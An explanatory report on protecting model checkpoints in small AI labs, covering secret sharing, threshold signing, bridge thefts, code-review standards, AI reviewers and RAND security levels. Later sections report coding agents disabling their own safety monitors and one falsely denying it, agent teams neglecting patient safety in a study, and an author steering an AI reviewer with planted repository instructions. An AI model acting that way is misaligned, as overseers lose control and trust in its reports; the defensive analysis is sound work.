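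From her share alone, Alice knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The slope would be 1 if the secret were 0, and 12 if the secret were 2. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so she learns nothing about the secret. This depends on using remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic with no negative numbers, someone with a share of 3 would know that the secret is at most 3.

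Splitting a real key works the same way, but with a much larger prime. Each share is about as long as the secret, so dividing the checkpoint would give every holder an 800-gigabyte file to store. Encrypting the checkpoint and dividing only the key is far more practical.

Whoever divides the key can see all of it. If Alice divides it on her laptop, she can keep a full copy and use it without the other holders. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that avoids this, in which the holders create the key jointly and it never exists in one place, even during setup.

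### Dishonest holders, absent holders and shared weaknesses

With k-of-n sharing, k − 1 dishonest holders cannot learn the key, and the lab can still recover it if n − k holders are absent. Raising k gives more protection against theft but less against absence. Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting each holder's share, independently of the others. Under 2-of-3 sharing, the intruder needs at least two shares, so the chance of theft is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent. The last column of the table also assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing their share for good.

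| Arrangement | Dishonest holders it withstands | Absent holders it withstands | Chance of theft | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has the key | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Three people each have the whole key | 0 | 2 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, which gives 2-of-3 and 3-of-5, because it protects equally well against both dangers.

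In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research permanently lost the result of its online election because one of three trustees lost their part of the key. Counting the votes required all three parts. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that the association would hold the election again with a 2-of-3 key, which any two trustees can use. This makes it possible for two trustees to collude, which the original design was meant to prevent. The association could ask its members to vote again, but a lab that lost the key to its only copy of a model would have to pay for the training again.

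A dishonest holder can also give a wrong share. If Carl says 7 instead of 6, he and Alice compute 11 as the secret, and the checkpoint will not open. Alice can try again with Bob. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) gives verifiable secret sharing as the remedy, which adds checks that expose a false share.

The percentages in the table hold only if the risk of theft is independent for each share. If all three shares are in one cloud account, and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting into it, the chance of theft is 5 percent again. If the holders are otherwise independent but use the same password manager, and there is a 1 percent chance that a break-in there exposes all three shares, the total chance of theft rises from 0.7 percent to about 1.7 percent, and most of it comes from the password manager.

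### Signing or decrypting without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. The machine stores no secrets between checks, but it holds the whole key while signing, so someone who tampered with it could keep a copy and sign checks without the executives.

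Threshold signing and threshold decryption avoid this. Each holder uses their share to compute part of the answer, and someone combines the partial answers without seeing any of the shares. The encryption method RSA shows how this can work. With RSA, anyone can encrypt using public numbers, but decrypting takes a private one. Let the public numbers be 33 and 3 and the private number 7, which are far too small to be secure but easy to check:

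1. To encrypt the number 4, compute 4³ = 64, which leaves 31 modulo 33.
2. To decrypt it in the ordinary way, compute 31⁷, which leaves 4.
3. To decrypt it jointly, first split the private number as 7 = 3 + 4. Alice holds 3 and Bob holds 4.
4. Alice computes 31³, which leaves 25. Bob computes 31⁴, which leaves 16.
5. Multiplying the two results gives 400, which leaves 4.

Alice and Bob have decrypted the number without either of them, or any computer, holding the 7. This version needs both people, but k-of-n versions also exist. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev note that similar methods work for several NIST-approved standard algorithms.

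The advantage is greater for signing than for decrypting. A signature authorizes one payment and is harmless to publish, while decryption produces the secret itself, which someone has to receive. A lab can limit the damage by giving each checkpoint its own key and encrypting all of those keys with one master key that the researchers hold in shares. Threshold decryption then opens one checkpoint at a time. An intruder who controls the computer that receives the result gets only that checkpoint, but could open every checkpoint if the lab rebuilt the master key there.

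These methods are hard to program correctly, and official standards are still some way off. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, asked cryptographers to submit designs with working code for public analysis. A small lab should use an established product instead of writing its own.

### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain, a public record of transactions kept by many computers, for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their coins on the larger Ethereum blockchain until they withdrew them. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. This is the same threshold as in 5-of-9 sharing by Shamir's method, except that each validator had its own key rather than a share of a single key.

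Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), published after the theft, explained that Sky Mavis ran four of the validators. In November 2021 the system had more users than it could easily handle, so the company asked the Axie DAO, an organization associated with the game, to help distribute free transactions. The DAO had its own validator and allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

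Three months later an attacker tricked one Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. The attacker used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and reach its four validators. The server that had handled the free transactions could still obtain the DAO's signature, which gave the attacker a fifth signature. On March 23, 2022, the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar). Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

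If nine independent operators had each had a 5 percent chance of being broken into, an attacker would have had about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting five signatures. Because breaking into Sky Mavis alone was enough, the attacker's chance was at least 1 in 20.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators. It raised the requirement to eight of nine signatures, replaced its own validators, and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. But extra validators help only if other people run them. The attacker would have been one signature short if someone had revoked the DAO's permission in December.

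With the higher requirement of eight validators, two slow ones are enough to stop every withdrawal. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not. Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals. It promised to repay users, partly with money from a $150 million funding round.

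### Multichain: every server in one person's account

Multichain ran a bridge between many blockchains. It used threshold signing, with key shares on separate servers, or nodes, maintained by different operators. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, claimed that Multichain's user agreement promised the nodes were "incapable of one-person control" (*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, Singapore High Court, 2024).

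On May 21, 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive from home. The rest of the team contacted the node operators, who could no longer access the servers. All of the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. These details come from the company's closing statement, which Binance published in full. The statement does not identify who revoked the operators' access.

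The bridge kept running for a while, but some transfers got stuck and the team could not repair them. On June 4 the chief executive's family got into the cloud account using information saved on a home computer. They let the engineers use that computer to fix two of the faults.

On July 7 someone moved users' money, more than $127 million according to the court, out of the bridge to unknown addresses. The chief executive's sister told the team that the account's records contained a login from Kunming, China, followed by the transfers. Two days later she moved the remaining money, which The Block put at $220 million, to addresses she controlled, saying she did so to preserve it. The family said the police then detained her too. Multichain announced on July 14 that it was closing, according to CryptoSlate's *Multichain halts operations following CEO’s arrest; MULTI plunges 15%*.

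It is still unclear from these accounts who took the $127 million. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis thought either hackers or insiders could have taken it, and suggested that the culprit may have gained control of the divided keys, according to International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*. The Fantom Foundation argued that the theft was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control of the assets. It won about $2.2 million by default because Multichain did not take part in the case. The judge relied mainly on Fantom's version of the facts and made no finding on whether it was right.

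Multichain's own statement is enough to establish the main weakness, since the company had little reason to invent something so damaging. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* describes threshold schemes as a way to prevent any one operator from becoming a critical point of failure. At Multichain, anyone who got into a single cloud account could apparently move the money, and without that account the team could not maintain the servers. Multichain was therefore as exposed to theft, and to one person's absence, as if that person had held the whole key.

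Besides the key servers, the team had lost access to the company's operating funds and its investors' money, which the chief executive also controlled. Nobody else could take down the website, so the team had to ask the public to warn people not to use it.

### Looking after the shares of a checkpoint's key

A lab that divides a checkpoint's key should count how many separate break-ins, or how many dishonest people, it would take to collect k shares. An unrestricted administrator can reduce that number to one. For example, Alice could collect shares kept on separate laptops if she can manage every laptop remotely, or shares kept in personal accounts if she can reset the passwords through the lab's email system. The lab should list every share that each person and each account could reach, including through password resets and backups.

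Shamir pointed out that a company can give some people more power by giving them more shares. In his example, any three shares can sign a check, and the president holds three. A founder may want the same privilege for emergencies, but then the founder, or anyone who breaks into the founder's account, can open the checkpoint alone. Sky Mavis held similar power through its four validators and the permission the DAO had never revoked.

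Temporary arrangements need an end date that the system enforces. The Axie DAO's permission began as a sensible response to a busy month, much like Carl giving Bob his share before a long flight. A system can cancel a permission, but Carl's handover is harder to undo because Bob may remember the share or have written it down.

The lab can instead replace all the shares without changing the key by picking a new random slope. In the earlier example, changing the slope from 9 to 4 gives Alice 9, Bob 0 and Carl 4. Any two of these new shares still give 5, but Alice's old share and Bob's new one give 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, which is the wrong key. An intruder who steals one share this year and another next year therefore can't combine them to recover the key if the lab has replaced the shares in between.

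This works only if the holders delete their old shares, because any two old shares still reveal the key. If Bob already has Carl's old share as well as his own, it is too late, and the lab has to encrypt the checkpoint again with a new key and destroy every copy that the old key can open. It has to do the same if two researchers leave and might have kept their shares.

A lab should also replace the shares as soon as it knows one is missing. With one share gone, a 2-of-3 key needs both remaining holders, and losing another share would lock the lab out for good. People may not notice that they have lost something they never use, so every few months the holders should practice opening a dummy checkpoint with their real shares on a computer the lab trusts, rotating the pairs to test every share. They should keep at least one share outside the lab's cloud account and make sure that somebody besides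 the account's owner can pay the bill and reach the encrypted files. Otherwise the lab could lose access to the files even if it still had every share.

### Copies and decrypted weights

Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to notice than a stolen checkpoint. Both bridges recorded their transfers on public blockchains, where anyone could see the amounts and trace the funds, yet it took six days for a customer to notice that Ronin's coins were gone. A lab whose checkpoint is copied has only its own records to rely on, and it cannot make up for the loss by raising money, as Sky Mavis did for its users.

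A bigger limitation is that a divided key protects a checkpoint only while the checkpoint is encrypted. The servers that train or run the model need it decrypted, and anyone who controls those servers can copy it without using the key. For example, two honest holders might approve decryption so that a training run can resume, and a server administrator could then steal the model.

The lab could leave the last few checkpoints readable on the training cluster, so that a failed job can restart without waiting for two people, and encrypt the rest. With public-key encryption such as RSA, the training program can encrypt new checkpoints automatically using only the public key, so saving needs no approval. The key holders would have to act only when someone wants to open an older checkpoint, a backup or a finished model that is not in use.

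The readable copies still need other protection. The lab can limit who logs in to the cluster, block large transfers out of it, and delete old readable copies once it has encrypted versions of them.

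## Code review with one or two maintainers, and whether an AI reviewer counts

Anyone who can change the training program can reach the decrypted weights without involving the key holders. One extra line could save a second copy of every checkpoint to a server outside the lab. If the program encrypts its checkpoints with the lab's public key, the person editing it could substitute their own key. Similarly, anyone who can change the deployment code can replace the model for every user by changing one file path, much as one xAI employee's edit changed Grok's instructions for everyone.

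Someone who can make such changes alone effectively has READ and RELEASE, even if the lab never granted them. Code review closes this route by requiring a second person to read and approve each change before it joins the shared code. This works only if unreviewed code never runs in jobs that can reach the valuable checkpoints. Researchers run unfinished code all day, and nobody will review every experiment, so the lab could let unreviewed code run on a separate part of the cluster that has only small test models and no internet connection.

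### Protected branches and their administrators

Programmers keep shared code in a repository, where the main branch is the version everyone relies on. To change it, a programmer edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which shows colleagues exactly what would change. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a lab can block changes to the main branch unless they come through a pull request approved by a set number of people with write access. This feature requires a paid plan for private repositories, where labs normally keep their training code.

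By default, the restrictions do not apply to administrators. If all five researchers are administrators, each can still change the training code alone. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" extends the restrictions to administrators, and a small lab should turn it on. But someone who can edit the rules can still switch off the review requirement, merge a change, and switch the requirement back on. The lab should therefore send a record of every rule change to the append-only log that the administrator does not control.

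An approval can also go stale. Suppose Bob approves a harmless pull request, and Alice then adds a line and merges it. GitHub can cancel approvals whenever the proposed changes are edited, or require approval of the latest edits from someone other than the person who made them. GitHub considers canceling approvals safer if the lab is worried about people slipping new content into approved pull requests.

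Code in a pull request can run before anyone has approved it, because repositories often have automated jobs, which GitHub calls workflows, that test each pull request. These workflows may hold passwords for other systems. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that when Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, submits code, the workflows wait until a human approves the run. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this wait to get test results faster, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository. If a workflow also holds a password for the checkpoint storage, the code could copy the model before a reviewer has opened the pull request. The simplest precaution is to keep that password out of any workflow that runs on unreviewed code.

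### What software standards ask of tiny teams

Two software security standards address code review directly. One of them, *Source*, is part of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework and has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system, which keeps every past version of the code. Level 2 adds a reliable history of who changed what and when, and Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organization's own rules. A developer working alone could meet these three levels. Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, with no exception for small teams. Solo developers were evidently considered from the start, because an early SLSA draft used a repository with just one trusted person as an example.

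The two people at Level 4 can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is not a trusted person. Both must approve the final version, including any edits made during review. SLSA also requires the system to track whether each rule has applied continuously. If an administrator turns review off for ten minutes and a change goes in, the lab can claim continuous review only from a later starting point. Tracking makes such a bypass harder to hide but doesn't prevent it.

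The other standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) has three levels:

- **Level 1** is for projects with any number of maintainers (the people who look after the code) or users. Nobody may change the main branch directly, but one person can comply by opening a pull request and merging it.
- **Level 2** is for code projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users. It adds automated tests and a list of everyone with access to sensitive resources, but still no second approver.
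- **Level 3** is for code projects with a large number of regular users. The system must require "at least one non-author human approval of the changes before merging".

Level 3 applies regardless of how many maintainers a project has. A popular project with one maintainer therefore belongs at Level 3, which requires a second human, and can comply only by finding one.

An AI lab that borrows from the OpenSSF levels should choose one based on what its code can access rather than how many people use it. Training code may have only five users, all on the staff, yet give access to a model that cost millions of dollars to train. This suggests Level 3 for any code that handles checkpoints.

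### The xz backdoor: when the second maintainer is the attacker

XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most Linux systems. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. During 2022, messages from other accounts, probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin had limited time for the project and gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility. By 2023, Jia Tan could publish new versions.

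In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it the next month while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the Jia Tan account.

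Jia Tan, the second maintainer of XZ Utils, could publish a release alone. Adding a second maintainer therefore made the project look safer but only increased the number of people who could plant a backdoor. Requiring both maintainers to approve each release would have forced Jia Tan to get the code past Lasse Collin, the other maintainer.

Even that might have failed, because Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in binary files that looked like test data, which a reviewer cannot read line by line. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed them. OpenSSF bans unreviewable binary files even at Level 1, but a compression program has good reasons to keep some compressed files for testing. AI labs have the same difficulty with checkpoints, because nobody can tell by reading a file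 of weights whether someone has altered it.

A lab of one or two people could come under similar pressure without any fake accounts, perhaps because a customer insists on two-person review by the end of the quarter and a helpful contractor is available. At Level 3, OpenSSF requires a policy of vetting people before giving them greater access to sensitive resources. SLSA's "untrusted person" role suits newcomers because it lets them propose and review changes but not approve them. The lab could keep the contractor in that role while it confirms their identity and talks to previous clients. Even after promotion, the contractor would not need READ or ADMIN to approve code. Without those permissions, they could block Alice's changes but could not copy the model directly.

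### Whether an AI system may give the second approval

An AI reviewer looks like an easy way out for a lab that cannot find another person. The rules differ on whether its approval is enough:

| Rule | Who can give the required approvals | Is one AI approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA Level 4 | Two trusted persons, both human | No |
| OpenSSF Level 3 | A human other than the author | No |
| GitHub, default settings | People with write access | No |
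| GitHub, with Copilot approvals turned on | People with write access, or Copilot | Yes, if the lab requires only one |

The standards fairly clearly require a human approver. SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to suggest and approve code changes, and the OpenSSF working draft keeps the requirement for a human approver unchanged. Under SLSA, an organization may let a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates outside software packages, merge its own changes without review, but the robot cannot stand in for one of the two people. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that "cannot be unilaterally influenced", which would exclude a bot that Alice alone can reprogram.

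In September 2026, GitHub announced that an approval from Copilot, its AI reviewer, can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can turn it on and choose which files Copilot may approve. If a five-person lab requires one approval and turns the feature on for every file, one developer can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another human seeing it.

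SOC 2 gives auditors more discretion than either standard does, so a lab that wants to rely on Copilot's approvals should ask its auditor before the examination period starts whether they count as review.

### What an AI reviewer is good for

An AI reviewer is most useful where code review in a small lab is weakest. According to GitHub, a Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so work can continue when the other maintainer is unavailable. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also review very large pull requests, which a tired colleague might skim. A human reviewer may hesitate to question code written by a friend or by the founder who pays their salary, and an AI reviewer has neither relationship. If the other maintainer would approve a pull request without opening it, even a mediocre automated review would be an improvement.

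These are good reasons to run an AI review on every change, but weaker reasons to let it replace Bob, partly because the author can influence it. A repository can contain instructions for Copilot, such as which checks to apply. GitHub says Copilot reads these from the author's branch, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. Alice could therefore add a sentence saying that uploads to a certain address are a normal backup, and Copilot would read it while reviewing the upload code. Bob would at least see the new sentence if he reviewed the change. Alice can also choose the lower of two effort levels when she requests the AI review. The lab can reduce the problem by barring Copilot from approving changes to its own instructions, to the workflows, or to any code that runs with access to checkpoints.

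A dishonest author can also keep rewording a malicious change to get it past an AI reviewer. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, after 7 attempts and about 90 percent after 22. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but the author could practice on a private copy of the code, where colleagues would not see the failures. A human reviewer who has rejected one strange upload will probably be suspicious of the next.

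If an AI system also wrote the code, an AI reviewer may share its blind spots. Suppose 2 percent of AI-written changes expose a checkpoint by mistake. A reviewer that independently misses one in ten of these would let through 2 bad changes in every 1,000 AI-written changes. A reviewer that misses six in ten, because it reasons like the system that made the mistake, would let through 12. Since August, GitHub has allowed automatic Copilot reviews of code that Copilot's own agent wrote, which makes such overlap quite likely. A reviewer from a different developer might help, though different models can still make the same mistakes.

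A lab can test its own reviewer by planting defects, just as it tests its log reviews with a dummy download. It might write 30 changes that each leak a harmless test file, mix them with ordinary work, and count how many the reviewer flags. Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt, because a reviewer that misses 9.5 percent of such changes still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 30. The result also applies only to the kinds of leak the lab thought of.

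Nobody can hold an AI reviewer responsible for what it approves. A colleague who knowingly approves a theft risks dismissal and prosecution, which is one reason a thief may hesitate to ask for a colleague's approval. If an AI reviewer approves a harmful change, responsibility falls on whoever decided to trust it, and in a small lab that person may also have written the change.

### Reviewing agents that checked too little

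*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents make up for one another's oversights. It compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, so the total budget was $100,000. Twenty-eight had sepsis, and treating the necessary 27 at $4,000 each would alone cost $108,000. The experiment therefore showed which goal the agents gave up.

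Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A lab therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

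Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers who had to approve each part before its programmer could finish. They tried a dedicated reviewer for every programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling the reviewers to consider the whole system's safety and request changes if they found a problem.

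The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the complete software less often and were less likely to try to fix a harm they found. On the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team after the analysis adjusted for the model. The difference fell to 4 points once the analysis also accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and attempted a fix. This explanation fit the news task less well, and it rests partly on another AI model's reading of the agents' transcripts.

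The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. But the lead could modify any file, which is more power than a lab should give a reviewer of checkpoint code. A lab could instead make one person responsible for asking whether a change exposes the weights, and let that person block the change but not rewrite it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version. Their experiment also did not include a saboteur, so it is better evidence about overlooked problems than about deliberate theft.

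### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interfered with its monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying another project's code when it took out the monitor that watched it, and it falsely denied this to the programmer. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

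*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) notes that both incidents happened during routine coding tasks. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

Either explanation gives a small lab reason to worry. Its substitute for separation of duties may be an alert that messages everyone when someone downloads a checkpoint by hand. An agent with permission to edit the alert system could disable that alert while trying to reduce unwanted messages. The lab should require a human other than the requester to approve any change to alerts or logs. That person should read the changed lines rather than rely on the agent's description of them, because the GPT-6 Astra agent gave a false account of its work.

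### Agents that use a researcher's login

Many coding agents run on a researcher's computer and use whatever logins they find there. The storage system can't distinguish a download by Alice's agent from one by Alice. If she runs ten agents, the lab still has only one person's approval, because all ten follow her instructions and anyone who takes over her account can redirect them. The OpenSSF draft defines an administrator as any human who can modify settings, so a list of administrators based on that definition could include Alice but omit every agent that can use her login.

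Agents can reduce the number of people who independently review a change. Suppose Alice's agent changes the code that saves checkpoints, and Bob has told his own agent to work through his pending reviews overnight. The record will show that Alice wrote the change and Bob approved it at 2:40 a.m., though neither of them read it. A thief who took over Alice's account would then need only Bob's agent to approve a malicious change, so one person could be enough even though the lab believes it requires two (k = 2).

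If a repository requires approvals, GitHub sensibly doesn't let the person who asked Copilot to write a change supply one of them, according to its *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says this is meant to ensure an independent review, and that a human must approve Copilot's pull requests before they merge. A lab that has also turned on Copilot's approvals should use a dummy change to check that its own repository still requires a human's approval.

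The rule depends on the system being able to identify who gave the instructions. If Alice controls a bot account that the lab created itself, she may be able to have the bot submit a change and then approve the change under her own name. The lab should treat whoever instructs an agent as the author of its work. In a lab of two, this means Bob has to approve whatever Alice's agents write, and nothing can be merged into the main branch while he is away.

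Each agent should also have its own account, with access only to what its task requires and no power to approve changes or edit the rules. The log will then show which actions were Alice's and which were her agents'. This separation fails if an agent can open her browser, where she may already be signed in with permission to approve changes. A physical security key does not prevent this if the site asks for it only at sign-in, because the agent can use the open session. Researchers could approve changes from a phone or a second laptop that no agent can control.

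## Rules written for model weights, applied to a small lab

None of the accounting rules, security certificates or code review standards is mainly about model weights, so a lab has to adapt them. RAND's 2024 report is entirely about preventing the theft of weights. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which people in the field now commonly use to describe how well a company protects its models. RAND had the largest AI companies in mind, so while a lab of five can follow some of the measures as written, others assume a security department several times the lab's size.

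### The five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. With the experts' help, it then estimated how likely five groups of attackers, each more capable than the last, were to succeed with each method. Each group corresponds to a security level. A safeguard against a method generally belongs to the level of the least capable group that could plausibly use that method, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

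| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A qualified team on call at all hours, possibly from an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and dishonest employees | At least two dozen people, or 5 percent of all staff if that is more |
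| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | About 100 people or more |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | No figure given |

RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams to adapt, not as a standard. In 2024, it considered SL5 out of reach for everyone. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that anything could seriously hinder the most capable states.

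The important step for separation of duties is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 does not cover dishonest insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A lab could therefore meet SL2 even if any of its researchers, acting alone, could take the model.

### What the measures cost

The table sorts RAND's main measures on insiders and access by what a small lab would mostly need in order to adopt them.

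| Level | Measure | Mostly requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Limit access to the staff who need it, and log who used the weights and when | Settings |
| SL2 | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops | Settings |
| SL2 | Require a physical security key for access, and ask for it again after a short time | Settings |
| SL2 | Record every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit, and control or search for stray copies | Settings |
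| SL2 | Have an accredited outside firm try to break in | Money |
| SL3 | Make all access expire unless someone renews it | Settings |
| SL3 | Have at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, with no way around the rule | People |
| SL3 | Have several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights | People |
| SL3 | Have security staff review sensitive actions before they happen | People |
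| SL3 | Screen everyone who has access to the weights every six months | Money |
| SL3 | Store weights on machines that no other organization shares | Money |
| SL3 | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard | Money |
| SL4 | Wait at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to the weights | Settings |
| SL4 | Guard the machines so that no one or two people can reach them without further approval | People |
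| SL5 | Let nobody work on the system alone | People |

Many of the measures need only a change in settings, including the 24-hour wait at SL4. The wait gives several people time to see a change and block it, even if an attacker controls enough accounts to propose and approve it overnight. In the five-person lab, it would also give a human a chance to notice a change that Bob's agent had approved at 2:40 a.m. A day's delay matters little for access code that rarely changes. The lab would need a separate procedure for urgent repairs, and one person must not be able to invoke it alone.

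SL3 also includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, stored on a poorly protected server, that sets off an alert if anyone opens it. Many experts told RAND that decoys don't work. They are especially weak against insiders in a lab of five, because whoever set one up knows to avoid it and the others may well have heard about it.

### Where a lab of five runs out of people

A lab of five can reach SL2 if it has the money. If five researchers shared on-call duty around the clock, each would be on call for about 34 hours a week, and they would also need to know how to respond to a break-in. RAND lets an outside firm do this work instead.

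The lab has too few people to meet SL3, the first level meant to stop a dishonest employee. SL3 calls for two dozen security staff or 5 percent of all employees, whichever is larger. Two dozen is nearly five times the size of the whole lab, and it is the minimum for any company with 480 or fewer employees. RAND also calls for at least one member of the security team to have first-hand experience with state-backed hackers. An outside firm could supply some of this expertise, but SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights.

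The lab can still adopt SL3's approval rules. If Alice asks to copy a checkpoint to a new data center, the founder could approve as the senior executive, Bob could approve as the other person, and Carl could do the security review. That leaves one person to cover absences. But the lab can't easily make Carl as independent as a security department, which has no stake in whether an experiment finishes this week, because he may be waiting for the same results as Alice.

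Some of the SL3 limits are so easy for a small lab to meet that they give it almost no protection. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output, 50 to use the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. A lab of five meets all three limits even if everyone can copy the weights. The experts disagreed about how far to cut access, and some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Cutting access reduces the number of potential thieves, but anyone who still has it could steal the weights without an accomplice.

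A small lab has an advantage in noticing when a colleague's behavior changes. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Five people who work together every day may notice more than a large department would, but they need someone outside the lab to tell.

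RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending much on the next. For a small lab, two-person approval is a reasonable exception, because it costs little and SL2 has no other protection against insiders. RAND accepts that a company in a hurry may have to start on higher levels early.

A small lab can divide control over its checkpoints much more easily than it can divide what its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the methods that make AI systems better. Its central principle is compartmentalization, which means that each person learns only the part they need, and it recommends making this formal from the third level. Some insights fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so no storage system can require a second approval before they leave the lab. In a lab of five, everyone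 usually knows how the whole model works, and they would struggle to help one another if they didn't.

### What Anthropic requires of its own staff

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how a large developer applies dual authorization to weights. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that a break-in to one account will expose the weights.

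Anthropic introduced the rule as one of more than 100 new controls. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a large transfer would take long enough for someone to notice. The company calls these limits preliminary. It also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, but requires additional reviews for some changes.

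At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks. The same share of a five-person lab is about ten hours of work a week. That might be enough to review logs and test alerts, but not to design and maintain a hundred controls.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer insiders. It covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, and excludes "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. All five researchers in the small lab are sophisticated insiders under this definition, however little they know about hacking, so even the full standard would cover none of the lab's staff. Two-party control still makes theft harder for people with access, but Anthropic does not claim that its standard is enough to stop them.

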